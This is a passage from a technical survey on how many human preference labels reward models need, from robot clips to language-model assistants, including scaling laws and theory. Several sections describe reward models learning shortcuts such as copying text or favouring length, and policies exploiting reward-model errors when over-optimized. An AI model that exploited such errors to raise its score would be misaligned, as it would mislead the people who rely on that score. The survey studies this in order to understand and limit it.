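Recent methods mostly improve on parts of the PEBBLE loop. *SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs of clips with clearly different movements, so that people can compare them easily, and steers exploration towards the kinds of states people have preferred. In *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns to predict the effects of its actions, then plans movements that it expects to bring either a high reward or new information about the reward and the robot's surroundings. On ten Meta-World tasks, with budgets in line with earlier work, UBP2's success rate averaged 76.1% over the course of training, compared with about 61% for two methods from 2022. It averaged only 36.4% on sweeping and 29.9% on hammering, and the judge was again a program with access to the true reward.

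The number of comparisons has not fallen steadily. Lee and colleagues used 400 to 1,400 on the walker in 2021, and Park and colleagues tested 50 to 400 a year later. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) tests 500 to 5,000 on the same task, but with four simulated judges, some of whom may consistently prefer the worse clip. Some research has shifted from reducing the number of perfect labels needed to handling unreliable ones.

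*PAWS* (2026) tests agents that learn from recordings, using budgets of 50 and 500 comparisons on Meta-World. One older method in its tests gained little from the extra feedback, succeeding 12.7% of the time on average with 50 comparisons and 13.7% with 500.

Tests that use little human feedback remain hard to compare. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports better results than PEBBLE on the running cheetah with 100 human comparisons, but does not count pairs that people skipped. Hejna and Sadigh do count them, because people spend time on skipped pairs too.

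Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, replace comparisons with ratings of single clips, for example as bad, neutral or good. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, ratings did at least as well as PEBBLE and SURF with the same number of simulated labels, and a rating requires watching only one clip instead of two. In a separate test, eight people gave 100 ratings per task on one or two tasks, and the agents did only slightly worse than with simulated ratings. Such tests should be more common. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review which found that fewer than half of the algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tried with people other than their inventors.

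## Starting from a pretrained language model

The reward models for the robots and game-playing agents described so far started with random weights or, at best, with training on closely related tasks. Reward models for text have a better starting point in pretrained language models. A language model learns a lot about tone, grammar, facts and what a good answer looks like by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of writing. Developers can turn it into a reward model by replacing one layer.

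### Replacing the output layer

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did this at OpenAI with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It summarises the text so far in 1,280 numbers, and its output layer turns these into 50,257 scores, one for each token that could come next. The researchers put in an output layer that gives a single score:

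$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y)$$

Here $h(x, y)$ is the list of 1,280 numbers after the model has processed prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and $w$ is a list of weights that start random. These weights make up fewer than two in every million of the model's parameters, and the rest start with their pretrained values. Training then adjusts the network to fit people's choices, using each label only once so that the model doesn't memorise a small dataset.

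Judges saw four continuations of a text and picked the best, so the researchers extended the Bradley–Terry formula to four options:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0} + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3}}$$

where $b$ is the judge's choice. If one continuation leads the other three by one point, the predicted chance that the judge picks it is 48%. A choice among four conveys up to two bits instead of one, and the judge has to read the prompt only once.

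*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, gives another reason to start from a pretrained model. Meta built its reward models from versions of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge. A reward model that lacked some of the chat model's knowledge might favour invented facts.

### Why fewer labels may be enough

The Atari reward model had to learn from clicks what a ship was. The 1,280 numbers GPT-2 uses to represent a passage presumably already differ between cheerful and gloomy text, so labels are mostly needed to identify which differences matter. If only one of those numbers tracked cheerfulness, identifying it and whether higher is better would take about 11 bits, or roughly a dozen perfectly informative comparisons.

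Ziegler and colleagues needed about 5,000 human choices to teach GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone, and another 5,000 for vivid description. Fewer than 5,000 gave worse results, while 10,000 or 20,000 made little difference. The gap between a dozen and 5,000 isn't surprising, because a property such as cheerfulness is probably spread over many of the numbers, and people often disagree about which of four similar continuations is best. Training also pushes the policy toward text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

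Pretraining saves labels in the policy too. The policy starts as the same language model, and its training reward includes a penalty for moving away from that starting point:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is called the KL divergence. For positive continuations, the researchers adjusted $\beta$ to keep it at 10 nats over 24 tokens. Each token the policy writes is then, on average, about 1.5 times as likely as it was under the starting model. This divergence budget keeps the text fluent and on topic, so judges could concentrate on style and no labels had to teach grammar.

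Human labels still improved the results in a way that existing data could not. The researchers also trained GPT-2 with a classifier that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Judges preferred the model trained on 5,000 human choices to this model 77% of the time. Those choices were about the fiction itself, which has only some things in common with product reviews.

### Published budgets

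Developers used more human feedback as they moved on to harder and broader tasks. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early assistant from Anthropic. The most recent row comes from experimental reward models that Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained on Anthropic's human labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025).

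| Source | Task | Human judgements | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Continuing a story in a given style | 5,000 best-of-four choices per style | Labellers from Scale AI | Preferred to the starting model 86 to 88% of the time |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Summarising Reddit posts or news | 60,000 best-of-four choices per dataset | Labellers from Scale AI | Preferred to human-written summaries, but not to the first three sentences of the text |
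| Stiennon and colleagues | Summarising Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons | Contractors whom the researchers trained and monitored | Preferred to human-written summaries about 65% of the time, allowing for length |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Following written instructions | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers to each of about 33,000 prompts | 40 contractors | Preferred to GPT-3 85% of the time |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Helpful and harmless conversation | About 162,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers | Reward model picks the better answer in 86% of test cases, against a human average of 75% |
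| *Llama 2* | Helpful and safe conversation | 1,418,091 comparisons, plus 1.5 million from public datasets | Paid annotators | Reward models more accurate than GPT-4 on Meta's own tests |
| Wen and colleagues | General assistant | 5,000 comparisons | Anthropic's usual sources of labels | With Claude 4 Sonnet, better on average than a reward model trained without human labels |

Summarization took twelve times as many human choices as style, and the result was worse. Ziegler and colleagues' models mostly copied, and on news articles 98% of their sentences came straight from the source. Judges preferred these summaries to human-written ones, which worried the researchers. The researchers had told judges to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. If labels select among features a model already has, these seem to have selected "comes from the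 article" over "is a good summary", and more labels of the same kind would have reinforced this.

Fresh labels also mattered for summarization. When judges kept labeling new text as training went on, people preferred the resulting model's summaries about 65% of the time over those of a model trained only on labels for the starting model's text. For style, the choice made no difference. A summarizer has to change more during training than a style model does, so its early labels go out of date sooner.

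Stiennon and colleagues used about the same number of comparisons and got much better summaries. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a chat room and checked their work throughout. They also used larger models. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback beat human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries.

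Collecting the comparisons this carefully took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means at least 2,000 hours, the average comparison took at least about 110 seconds, whereas contractors had judged a pair of robot clips in 3 to 5 seconds. The amount of human feedback therefore grew far more from Atari to summaries when measured in hours than when measured in comparisons, which went from 5,500 to 64,832.

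Less public information is available after 2023. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the statistical review of the same name) reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent releases are Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, but the version of HelpSteer2 used to train reward models has only about 7,000 comparisons. The proportion of human to AI labels used to train the latest models is also unknown.

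Spending gives a rough idea of how much data developers buy. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks, as small. At the $1.30 per example that Banerjee and colleagues estimated from crowdworker costs, this would buy about 385,000 examples, though far fewer from experts. Developers can end up training on far fewer labels than they buy, because much of the early data goes to waste while the buyer and the vendor work out what they want.

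### Why totals rose while the need per task fell

The amount of human feedback grew from 5,000 choices to 1.4 million comparisons in four years, but the tasks also became broader. GPT-2 learned one style from its 5,000 choices, while InstructGPT's reward model had to score stories, summaries, translations, brainstorming and anything else customers asked for.

By a rough estimate, InstructGPT used between a tenth and two fifths as much feedback on summarization as Stiennon and colleagues' specialised model. Summarization made up 4.2% of the prompts that customers had submitted. If the same share applies to all 33,000 prompts, including those written by labellers, InstructGPT's reward model learned from about 1,400 rankings of summaries. A ranking of four answers conveys at most 4.6 bits and a ranking of nine at most 18.5, so the maximum total is between 6,400 and 25,600 bits. Stiennon and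 colleagues' comparisons, which covered only short summaries of Reddit posts, could convey up to 64,832 bits. Nobody tested the two models to the same standard, though, and InstructGPT may have been the weaker summariser.

Ouyang and colleagues sort prompts into only ten categories, and the largest, "generation", covers nearly half the prompts. Suppose instead that people ask an assistant for 1,000 kinds of thing, all equally often. InstructGPT would then have had 33 rankings per kind, Anthropic's assistant 162 comparisons, and Llama 2 about 1,400. Even the Llama 2 figure is well below the 5,500 comparisons used for one Atari game. With 10,000 kinds, the figure for each assistant would be a tenth as large.

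There is also good evidence that a label can help with more than one kind of request, contrary to the assumption behind dividing a budget evenly. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model learned only from Reddit posts, but it agreed with people about summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with one another. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its training data. A new kind of request may therefore need no labels of its own, as long as people judge its answers by the same standards as those for requests that already have labels.

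One reason Meta went on to collect 1.4 million comparisons is that its reward models were still improving, though slowly, when it stopped. Meta expected any gain in their accuracy to carry over to the chat model. The remaining gains were in difficult cases. On Meta's helpfulness test, the reward model agreed with annotators 81% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. As a chat model improves, it gives fewer bad answers, so more of the pairs are close in quality.

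Some of the labels were needed because Meta's chat model kept changing. Meta collected labels in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the model, each of which wrote differently from the last. A reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on new text, so Meta gathered new comparisons before each round. Anthropic did much the same on a smaller scale. It collected 86,000 comparisons of an early model's answers, 54,000 of answers that a reward model had helped to select, and 22,000 of answers from models updated about once a week.

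### Pretraining on votes and reverted edits

A language model is pretrained on text without labels showing which text is better. Websites contain plenty of information about this, because people vote on answers and undo bad edits. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used that information in a training stage called preference model pretraining, which comes after ordinary pretraining and before training on any human comparisons collected for the purpose.

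They drew on three sources:

- Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 5.8 million pairs of answers. An answer's score was $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded, with an extra point if the person who had asked the question accepted it. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 4, and one with 3 upvotes that nobody accepted scores 2.
- Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs of discussions that differed only in the final comment. The comment with more upvotes counted as better.
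- Wikipedia supplied 1.4 million pairs of passages from before and after an editor had removed suspected vandalism.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on smaller datasets, including Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, a test of common sense and five sets of ethical judgements. With 500 labelled pairs, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters. Smaller models didn't seem to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. The forum data had little in common with most of the test tasks, so the models had apparently learned something fairly general about what makes text better or worse.

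Training on the votes alone usually gave worse results than skipping the stage. The stage helped only when training also included next-word prediction on the better text in each pair. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained on votes alone learns superficial cues such as length, and that next-word prediction keeps it using what it has learned about language.

The researchers also put the word "GOOD" or "BAD" in front of each answer and trained the model to prefer the correct marking, rather than to score the winning answer above the losing one. If answer A beat answer B in a vote, the model learned to prefer "GOOD: A" to "BAD: A" and "BAD: B" to "GOOD: B". On average, this made the fine-tuned models about 5% more accurate with 500 pairs and 2% more accurate with 5,000.

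Their explanation is that pretraining on a detailed ranking can make later learning harder. Stack Exchange users may value things that the final judges don't, and the model then has to unlearn part of the ranking. To test this, they invented a ranking of 676 symbols and pretrained models on versions scrambled to different degrees. The more scrambled the version, the more labels a model needed to learn the original ranking. With enough scrambling, pretraining was worse than no pretraining. Public preferences therefore reduce the number of labels needed only to the extent that they resemble the preferences a developer wants.

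### WorldPM and POLAR

At Alibaba, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took the idea further in *WorldPM* by training models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. They chose Stack Exchange after comparing it with Reddit and Quora. Models trained only on its mathematics site did about as well on general tests as models trained on all its sites, which is more evidence that a preference learned on one subject carries over to others.

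They also tested how much forum pretraining adds when a developer has more labels. They fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on three preference datasets, with and without the forum stage. The averages below are unweighted and cover all 18 of their reward-model tests:

| Dataset for fine-tuning | Comparisons | Accuracy without forum pretraining | Accuracy with forum pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
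| HelpSteer2 | about 7,000 | 78.0% | 81.3% | 3.3 points |
| UltraFeedback | about 100,000 | 79.6% | 81.0% | 1.4 points |
| RLHFlow | about 800,000 | 82.0% | 82.3% | 0.3 points |

With forum pretraining, 7,000 comparisons did almost as well as 800,000 without it. The datasets differ in quality and subject as well as size, so the result doesn't cleanly measure how many labels the pretraining saved. But the gain from pretraining shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, which Askell and colleagues had also seen between 500 and 5,000 pairs, and it almost disappears at 800,000. Reward models seem to learn much of the same thing from forum votes as from purpose-made labels.

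The gains also depended on the kind of judgement. With 7,000 comparisons, forum pretraining raised accuracy on code from 60.8% to 69.3%, but accuracy at predicting which chatbot answers ordinary users prefer rose only from 64.8% to 66.7%. Before any fine-tuning, more forum data had steadily made the models better at spotting answers with deliberate flaws, and had made the largest model better on questions with a correct answer. Subjective tests, where people may want different things, showed no such trend. Wang and colleagues found that some of these tests favour long, heavily formatted answers, while forum training gradually made the models' scores depend less on style.

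*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) removes people from this stage. Its method, POLAR, collects text from many different language models and trains a reward model to recognise how closely an answer matches the behaviour of a given target policy. This needs no human votes, because the software records which model wrote each text. The paper reports that these reward models, with 1.8 to 7 billion parameters, give more accurate rewards and generalise better, and that they improve predictably with size. POLAR might save the labels needed to teach a reward model to notice differences, but somebody still has to choose the target policy, because recognising that two answers come from different policies doesn't show which policy is better.

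### Small datasets and the question of style

If a model already has most of the abilities it needs, it might learn as much from a few thousand good examples as from millions of ordinary ones. Meta got notably better results when it replaced millions of demonstrations from outside datasets with 27,540 written by its own annotators. *Llama 2* compares this to the finding of LIMA, a 2023 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, that a limited set of clean demonstrations can be enough to train a high-quality assistant.

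Without forum pretraining, a reward model trained on HelpSteer2's 7,000 comparisons was on average only 1.6 points less accurate than one trained on UltraFeedback, which has about fourteen times as many. On one test of harmlessness it scored 69%, compared with 60% for the model trained on 800,000 comparisons, and it also did slightly better on a set of answers designed to mislead reward models.

A common objection is that such small sets teach a model how a good answer sounds, not how to judge one. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Lin and colleagues that fine-tuning a language model for conversation mainly changes its stylistic words, such as the phrases that link one point to the next. Meta's experience also fits this. Its staff compared 180 human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's own and found that the model's were often just as good, yet Meta went on to collect over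 a million preference comparisons.

Reward models pick up style first. Early in Wang and colleagues' forum training, their model chose the better answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. Nearly all the later progress came from cases where the shorter answer was better. A developer who stopped early would have a reward model that mostly measured length. Even with 64,832 careful comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues' reward model had trouble with edits that improved a summary by shortening it. It preferred the edited version 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

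The objection is stronger for demonstrations than for HelpSteer2. When Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, their results on HelpSteer2's expert judgements hardly changed, while results on crowdsourced and GPT-4 judgements changed a lot. Careful labels evidently depend less on style. But the small dataset fell short in technical subjects. The reward model trained on it scored 73% on a mathematics test and 61% on a coding test, compared with 88% and 72% for the one trained on 800,000 comparisons. The small dataset's 7,000 general comparisons probably contain few wrong proofs, which can't be recognised by style alone.

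### Testing the conjecture

In 2018, Leike and colleagues conjectured that people might only have to point to concepts that a capable agent already has. Askell and colleagues' prompt is an early example. They wrote 14 conversations between a person and a helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and put them before each request. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing to help with something dangerous, but the language models often refused such requests anyway. With very little data, this kind of prompting could work better than fine-tuning.

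Wen and colleagues, including Leike, tested the conjecture more directly by removing the human labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization, starts with a handful of examples that carry random labels. It then goes through further examples and chooses labels $y_i$ for the inputs $x_i$ to maximise

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labels}) - (\text{number of contradictions})$$

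where $P$ is the probability that the language model gives a label after seeing all the others, and $\alpha$ sets how much this counts. The score is high when every label is easy to guess from the rest, which should happen when all of them follow a single concept that the model knows. Counting contradictions rules out trivial solutions, such as calling every answer better than its rival.

They tried this on Llama models that had no training beyond next-word prediction:

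| Task | Accuracy without examples | With labels from the model itself | With labels from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | about 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this claim true? | about 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | about 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) |

The models did little better than guessing when simply asked, but with their own labels they were almost as accurate as with correct ones. The knowledge must already have been in the models. On helpfulness, the model's own labels were a better guide than the crowdworkers' labels.

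The method did no better than chance on a preference that the model had no way to infer. The researchers pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, then asked the model which of two poems was better. A few human labels would presumably have been enough, since the word "sun" is easy to detect, but pretraining cannot reveal a preference peculiar to one person or company.

Wen and colleagues then trained reward models from Claude. With Claude 4 Sonnet, training on 5,000 pairs without human labels gave a reward model 6% better on average than training on 512 human labels. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, the advantage was 15%. Compared with training on 5,000 human labels, the method did slightly better with Haiku but worse with Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, where most of the reward models scored close to chance, the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. A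 few thousand good human labels therefore added something the model couldn't learn without them, at least on hard questions.

They also used the two kinds of Sonnet reward model to train assistants. The assistant trained without human labels matched the other on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Anthropic's production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants, and it should if anything have favoured the one trained on production labels.

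This strongly supports the hopeful half of the conjecture for concepts that are common in text. The effect also grows with model size, as it should if larger models learn the concepts better. On the true-or-false task, the method did somewhat worse than correct labels with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, but matched them with one of 70 billion. The total number of labels saved by ordinary pretraining is harder to estimate, because the projects in the table of budgets don't report results for a reward model trained from random weights on the same comparisons.

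Leike and colleagues also warned that a learner's built-in biases could lead it to the wrong rule, and the evidence supports this too. In both the copied summaries and the preference for length, a model learned an easier rule that fit most of the labels. Anthropic's 2022 reward model, which had both ordinary pretraining and preference model pretraining, made three confident mistakes on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each time, it scored a thorough, sophisticated but misleading answer above one admitting that the assistant didn't know.

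## What each further comparison buys

If a reward model scores long answers above good ones, the developer can collect more comparisons, but how much that helps depends on how many they already have. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of their summary comparisons. Each doubling of the number of comparisons raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8.

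Three doublings, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, add about 3.3 points. The first of those points requires a few thousand more comparisons, and the last requires over 20,000. Doubling the model's size helps about as much as tripling the number of comparisons. A larger model requires more computing instead of more human time, so a developer who is short of judges would usually do better to enlarge the model first.

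### Where the curve starts, and where it seems to stop

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model from the InstructGPT project as a simulated judge and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 comparisons it had judged. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, but four times as many comparisons helped a lot, so the models were limited by data rather than training time.

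Larger models improved faster above the threshold but needed nearly as many comparisons to reach it. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be specific to their set-up. The threshold is not a general minimum, since Askell and colleagues saw clear benefits from forum pretraining with only 500 labelled pairs, and robots with a few hand-picked features learned from ten questions.

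At the other end of the curve, the comparisons used to train a reward model are easily confused with the prompts used to train a policy. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained a policy on more than 200,000 prompts. Its predicted reward rose steadily, but its scores on maths and coding tests soon levelled off. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that adding prompts could make a policy worse. Performance fell noticeably when they raised the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50%, and they attributed the fall to a shortage of good prompts.

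Hou and colleagues found that their reward model kept improving with more data. They trained it on solutions to 11,000 maths problems and had it pick the best of 4 or 64 new solutions. With 40 solutions per problem, performance rose almost linearly as they went from an eighth of the problems to all of them. For a given total number of solutions, adding problems helped more than adding solutions to each problem. Asghari and colleagues cite this work as evidence that more preference data brings little gain with current methods, but that doesn't follow from results on training the policy on more prompts, which requires no human judgments.

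The labels in that test recorded whether a solution was correct, which is much less ambiguous than a preference. On a test of general preferences, a policy trained with a 9-billion-parameter reward model did better than one trained with a 32-billion-parameter reward model. Hou and colleagues suspect the larger reward model learned the noise in the labels.

### What a noisy label is worth

Stiennon and colleagues compared their own judgements and agreed with one another 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. Suppose that one summary in each pair really is better and that each judge picks the wrong one with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the other. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

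$$(1-\epsilon)^2 + \epsilon^2 = 0.73$$

This gives an error rate of about 16%. By the earlier formula for judges who err at random, each label conveys at most $1 - H(0.16) = 0.36$ bits, so nearly three are needed to match one perfect label. At that rate, the 64,832 comparisons of summaries contain at most about 23,600 bits. Given the margin of error in the agreement figure, the maximum per label could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.44 bits. The contractors who supplied most of the labels agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, so their labels may have been slightly more informative.

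The assumption of equal and independent errors is rough. Judges disagree more over close calls, where picking the worse summary does little harm. But two judges who both like long summaries will agree even when they are both wrong, which makes the labels look better than they are.

Noise in the labels also makes a reward model's progress look smaller. If a judge errs 16% of the time, a reward model that is right with probability $a$ agrees with that judge with probability $0.16 + 0.68a$. Even a perfect reward model would therefore score only 84% on the judge's labels, and a measured gain of 1.1 points corresponds to a real gain of about 1.6 points.

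### Counting features

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how fast errors shrink in a simple case. They assume that each answer has $d$ known features and that its true reward is a weighted sum of them. The comparisons then only have to determine $d$ weights. With $n$ comparisons, and leaving out constants, the error is at most about

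$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of reward features takes twice as many for the same error. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

Within this theory, pretraining can save labels by reducing $d$, while the error still falls with the square root of $n$. In a language model, the features can be the numbers that feed the output layer. GPT-2 has 1,280 of them, so the 5,000 choices that Ziegler and colleagues needed for each style come to about four per feature. A network with random weights has no useful features yet and has to learn them from the labels. Counting all 774 million of GPT-2's parameters as features, with four choices for each, would overstate the need at about 3 billion choices, since the Atari reward models learned from far fewer comparisons than they had parameters.

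The relevant $d$ must be smaller than the raw number of features. Larger language models have more features, so by that count they should need more labels, yet Stiennon and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both found that larger reward models did better with the same data. Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful text to occupy only a small part of the available space. Perhaps larger models also have simpler representations of the differences people care about.

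Developers can also slightly reduce the human feedback they need by changing how they use rankings. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into pairs and fitted the reward model to those. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with plenty of data, fitting the whole ranking at once gives more accurate weights for the same human work.

### Comparisons that teach nothing new

The square-root rule only holds for differences that the comparisons cover. If people never compare an answer that cites a source with one that doesn't, no number of labels will show how much they value a citation. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four possible answers in which a policy that picks the answer with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, at every sample size. This happens because an answer with little evidence behind it can get a high estimate by luck, and the policy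 then picks it. Subtracting a safety margin from the reward of such answers makes the shortfall shrink as comparisons accumulate.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two properties that determine how many comparisons a reward model needs: the margin, or how clearly one answer beats the other, and connectivity, or how well the comparisons link different answers. For example, if people compare short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones, a reward model can't learn from the labels whether longer answers are better.

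Pukdee and colleagues also consider preferences that break the Bradley–Terry formula, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these choices. With more labels, the reward model approaches the closest match the formula allows, but no number of labels can remove the error that remains. Both the match and its error depend on how often each pair is compared.

Collecting labels during training doesn't improve the square-root rate in the standard proofs. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, present a method whose total shortfall over $T$ comparisons grows as $\sqrt{dT}$, so the average shortfall per comparison shrinks as $\sqrt{d/T}$. The proof also multiplies this by

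$$e^{\,2r_{\max} + r_{\max}/\beta}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $\beta$ again stand for the largest reward and the penalty for leaving the starting policy. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 160,000. Such a guarantee says very little about the numbers of labels that developers can afford. Li and Yan's method avoids the exponential factor, but only in a simpler setting.

### Why few labels limit optimization

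A reward model trained on few labels can still be useful if the policy stays close to its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a weaker penalty than the last for moving away from that point, and had people judge the summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, they got worse while the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

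Gao and colleagues measured this with their simulated judge. They let $x$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. When the policy simply writes many answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, the true reward follows

$$R(x) = x(\alpha - \beta x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the benefit of the first steps and $\beta$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty above.) The true reward peaks at $x = \alpha/2\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the peak is 1.25, at a divergence of 6.25 nats. Halving $\beta$ would double the peak to 2.5 and move it out to 25 nats. For reinforcement learning, they fitted a similar curve with $\log x$ in place of $x$ inside the brackets.

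Part of the shortfall comes from selection bias. If the reward model's errors vary as much as the true reward does, an answer that scores two points above average can be expected to be only one point better. This effect reduces the gain but never makes the policy worse. The decline after the peak probably comes from answers unlike any that the judge compared, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds.

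More comparisons raised the true reward and reduced over-optimization, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the number of comparisons. If a policy covers a total distance $x$ in $k$ rounds instead of one, with a new reward model trained on fresh labels for each, their formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra reward of $\beta x \log k$. This assumes that every round's reward model is as good as the first, which may take more labels.

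### A law for comparisons and divergence

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing formula. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$, they argue, the gain a policy can achieve grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

In their simplified version of the problem, every possible answer has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently of all the others. A fraction $p$ of the answers suit any given prompt. Someone picks $M$ pairs without knowing the rewards, and a judge compares them. The policy may then use the labels, but it can't move further than $K$ from a starting policy that ignores reward. They prove that its average gain is at most

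$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ exists because very good answers are rare, and a policy has to move a long way to produce them reliably. A standard inequality from information theory shows that, for any positive number $t$,

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

Choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ minimizes the right-hand side, giving $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. With a budget of 8 nats, the gain is therefore at most four standard deviations, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards.

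The limit from $M$ arises because the comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The best of $m$ draws from a bell curve is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, a margin that grows very slowly with $m$.

To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair once. For example, 5,000 comparisons are enough to rank 100 answers. The policy then picks the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt, or the highest in a random subset if $K$ is small. Since $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit when $M$ and $K$ are large. If the judge makes mistakes, ranking answers by their share of wins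 works almost as well once there are enough answers.

When $K$ is large enough not to matter, doubling the gain means doubling $\sqrt{\log M}$, and that means raising $M$ to its fourth power:

| Comparisons | Gain relative to 1,000 comparisons | Added by one more doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.15 | 3.7% |
| 100,000 | 1.29 | 3.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.41 | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 2.00 | 1.2% |

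If this is right, noisy labels hurt a large dataset less than the figure of 0.36 bits suggests. Counting each of the 64,832 summary comparisons as 0.36 of a perfect one would lower $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 5%.

The law also gives a rule for how hard to optimize: $K$ should be close to $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks over-optimization. Doubling the comparisons raises the budget by only 0.69 nats, roughly the difference between picking the best of 1,000 answers and the best of 2,000. The budget itself is harder to set because nobody knows $p$. With 5,000 comparisons, the rule gives 8.5 nats if $p$ is 1 and 3.9 nats if $p$ is 0.01.

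The proof explains why the gain stops growing, but not why it falls. It uses an ideal reward model that scores each answer by its expected reward given the labels. Optimizing harder against such a model can't lower the true reward on average. A network fitted to the same labels has errors that a policy can exploit, so exceeding the budget is risky in practice.

### Testing the law

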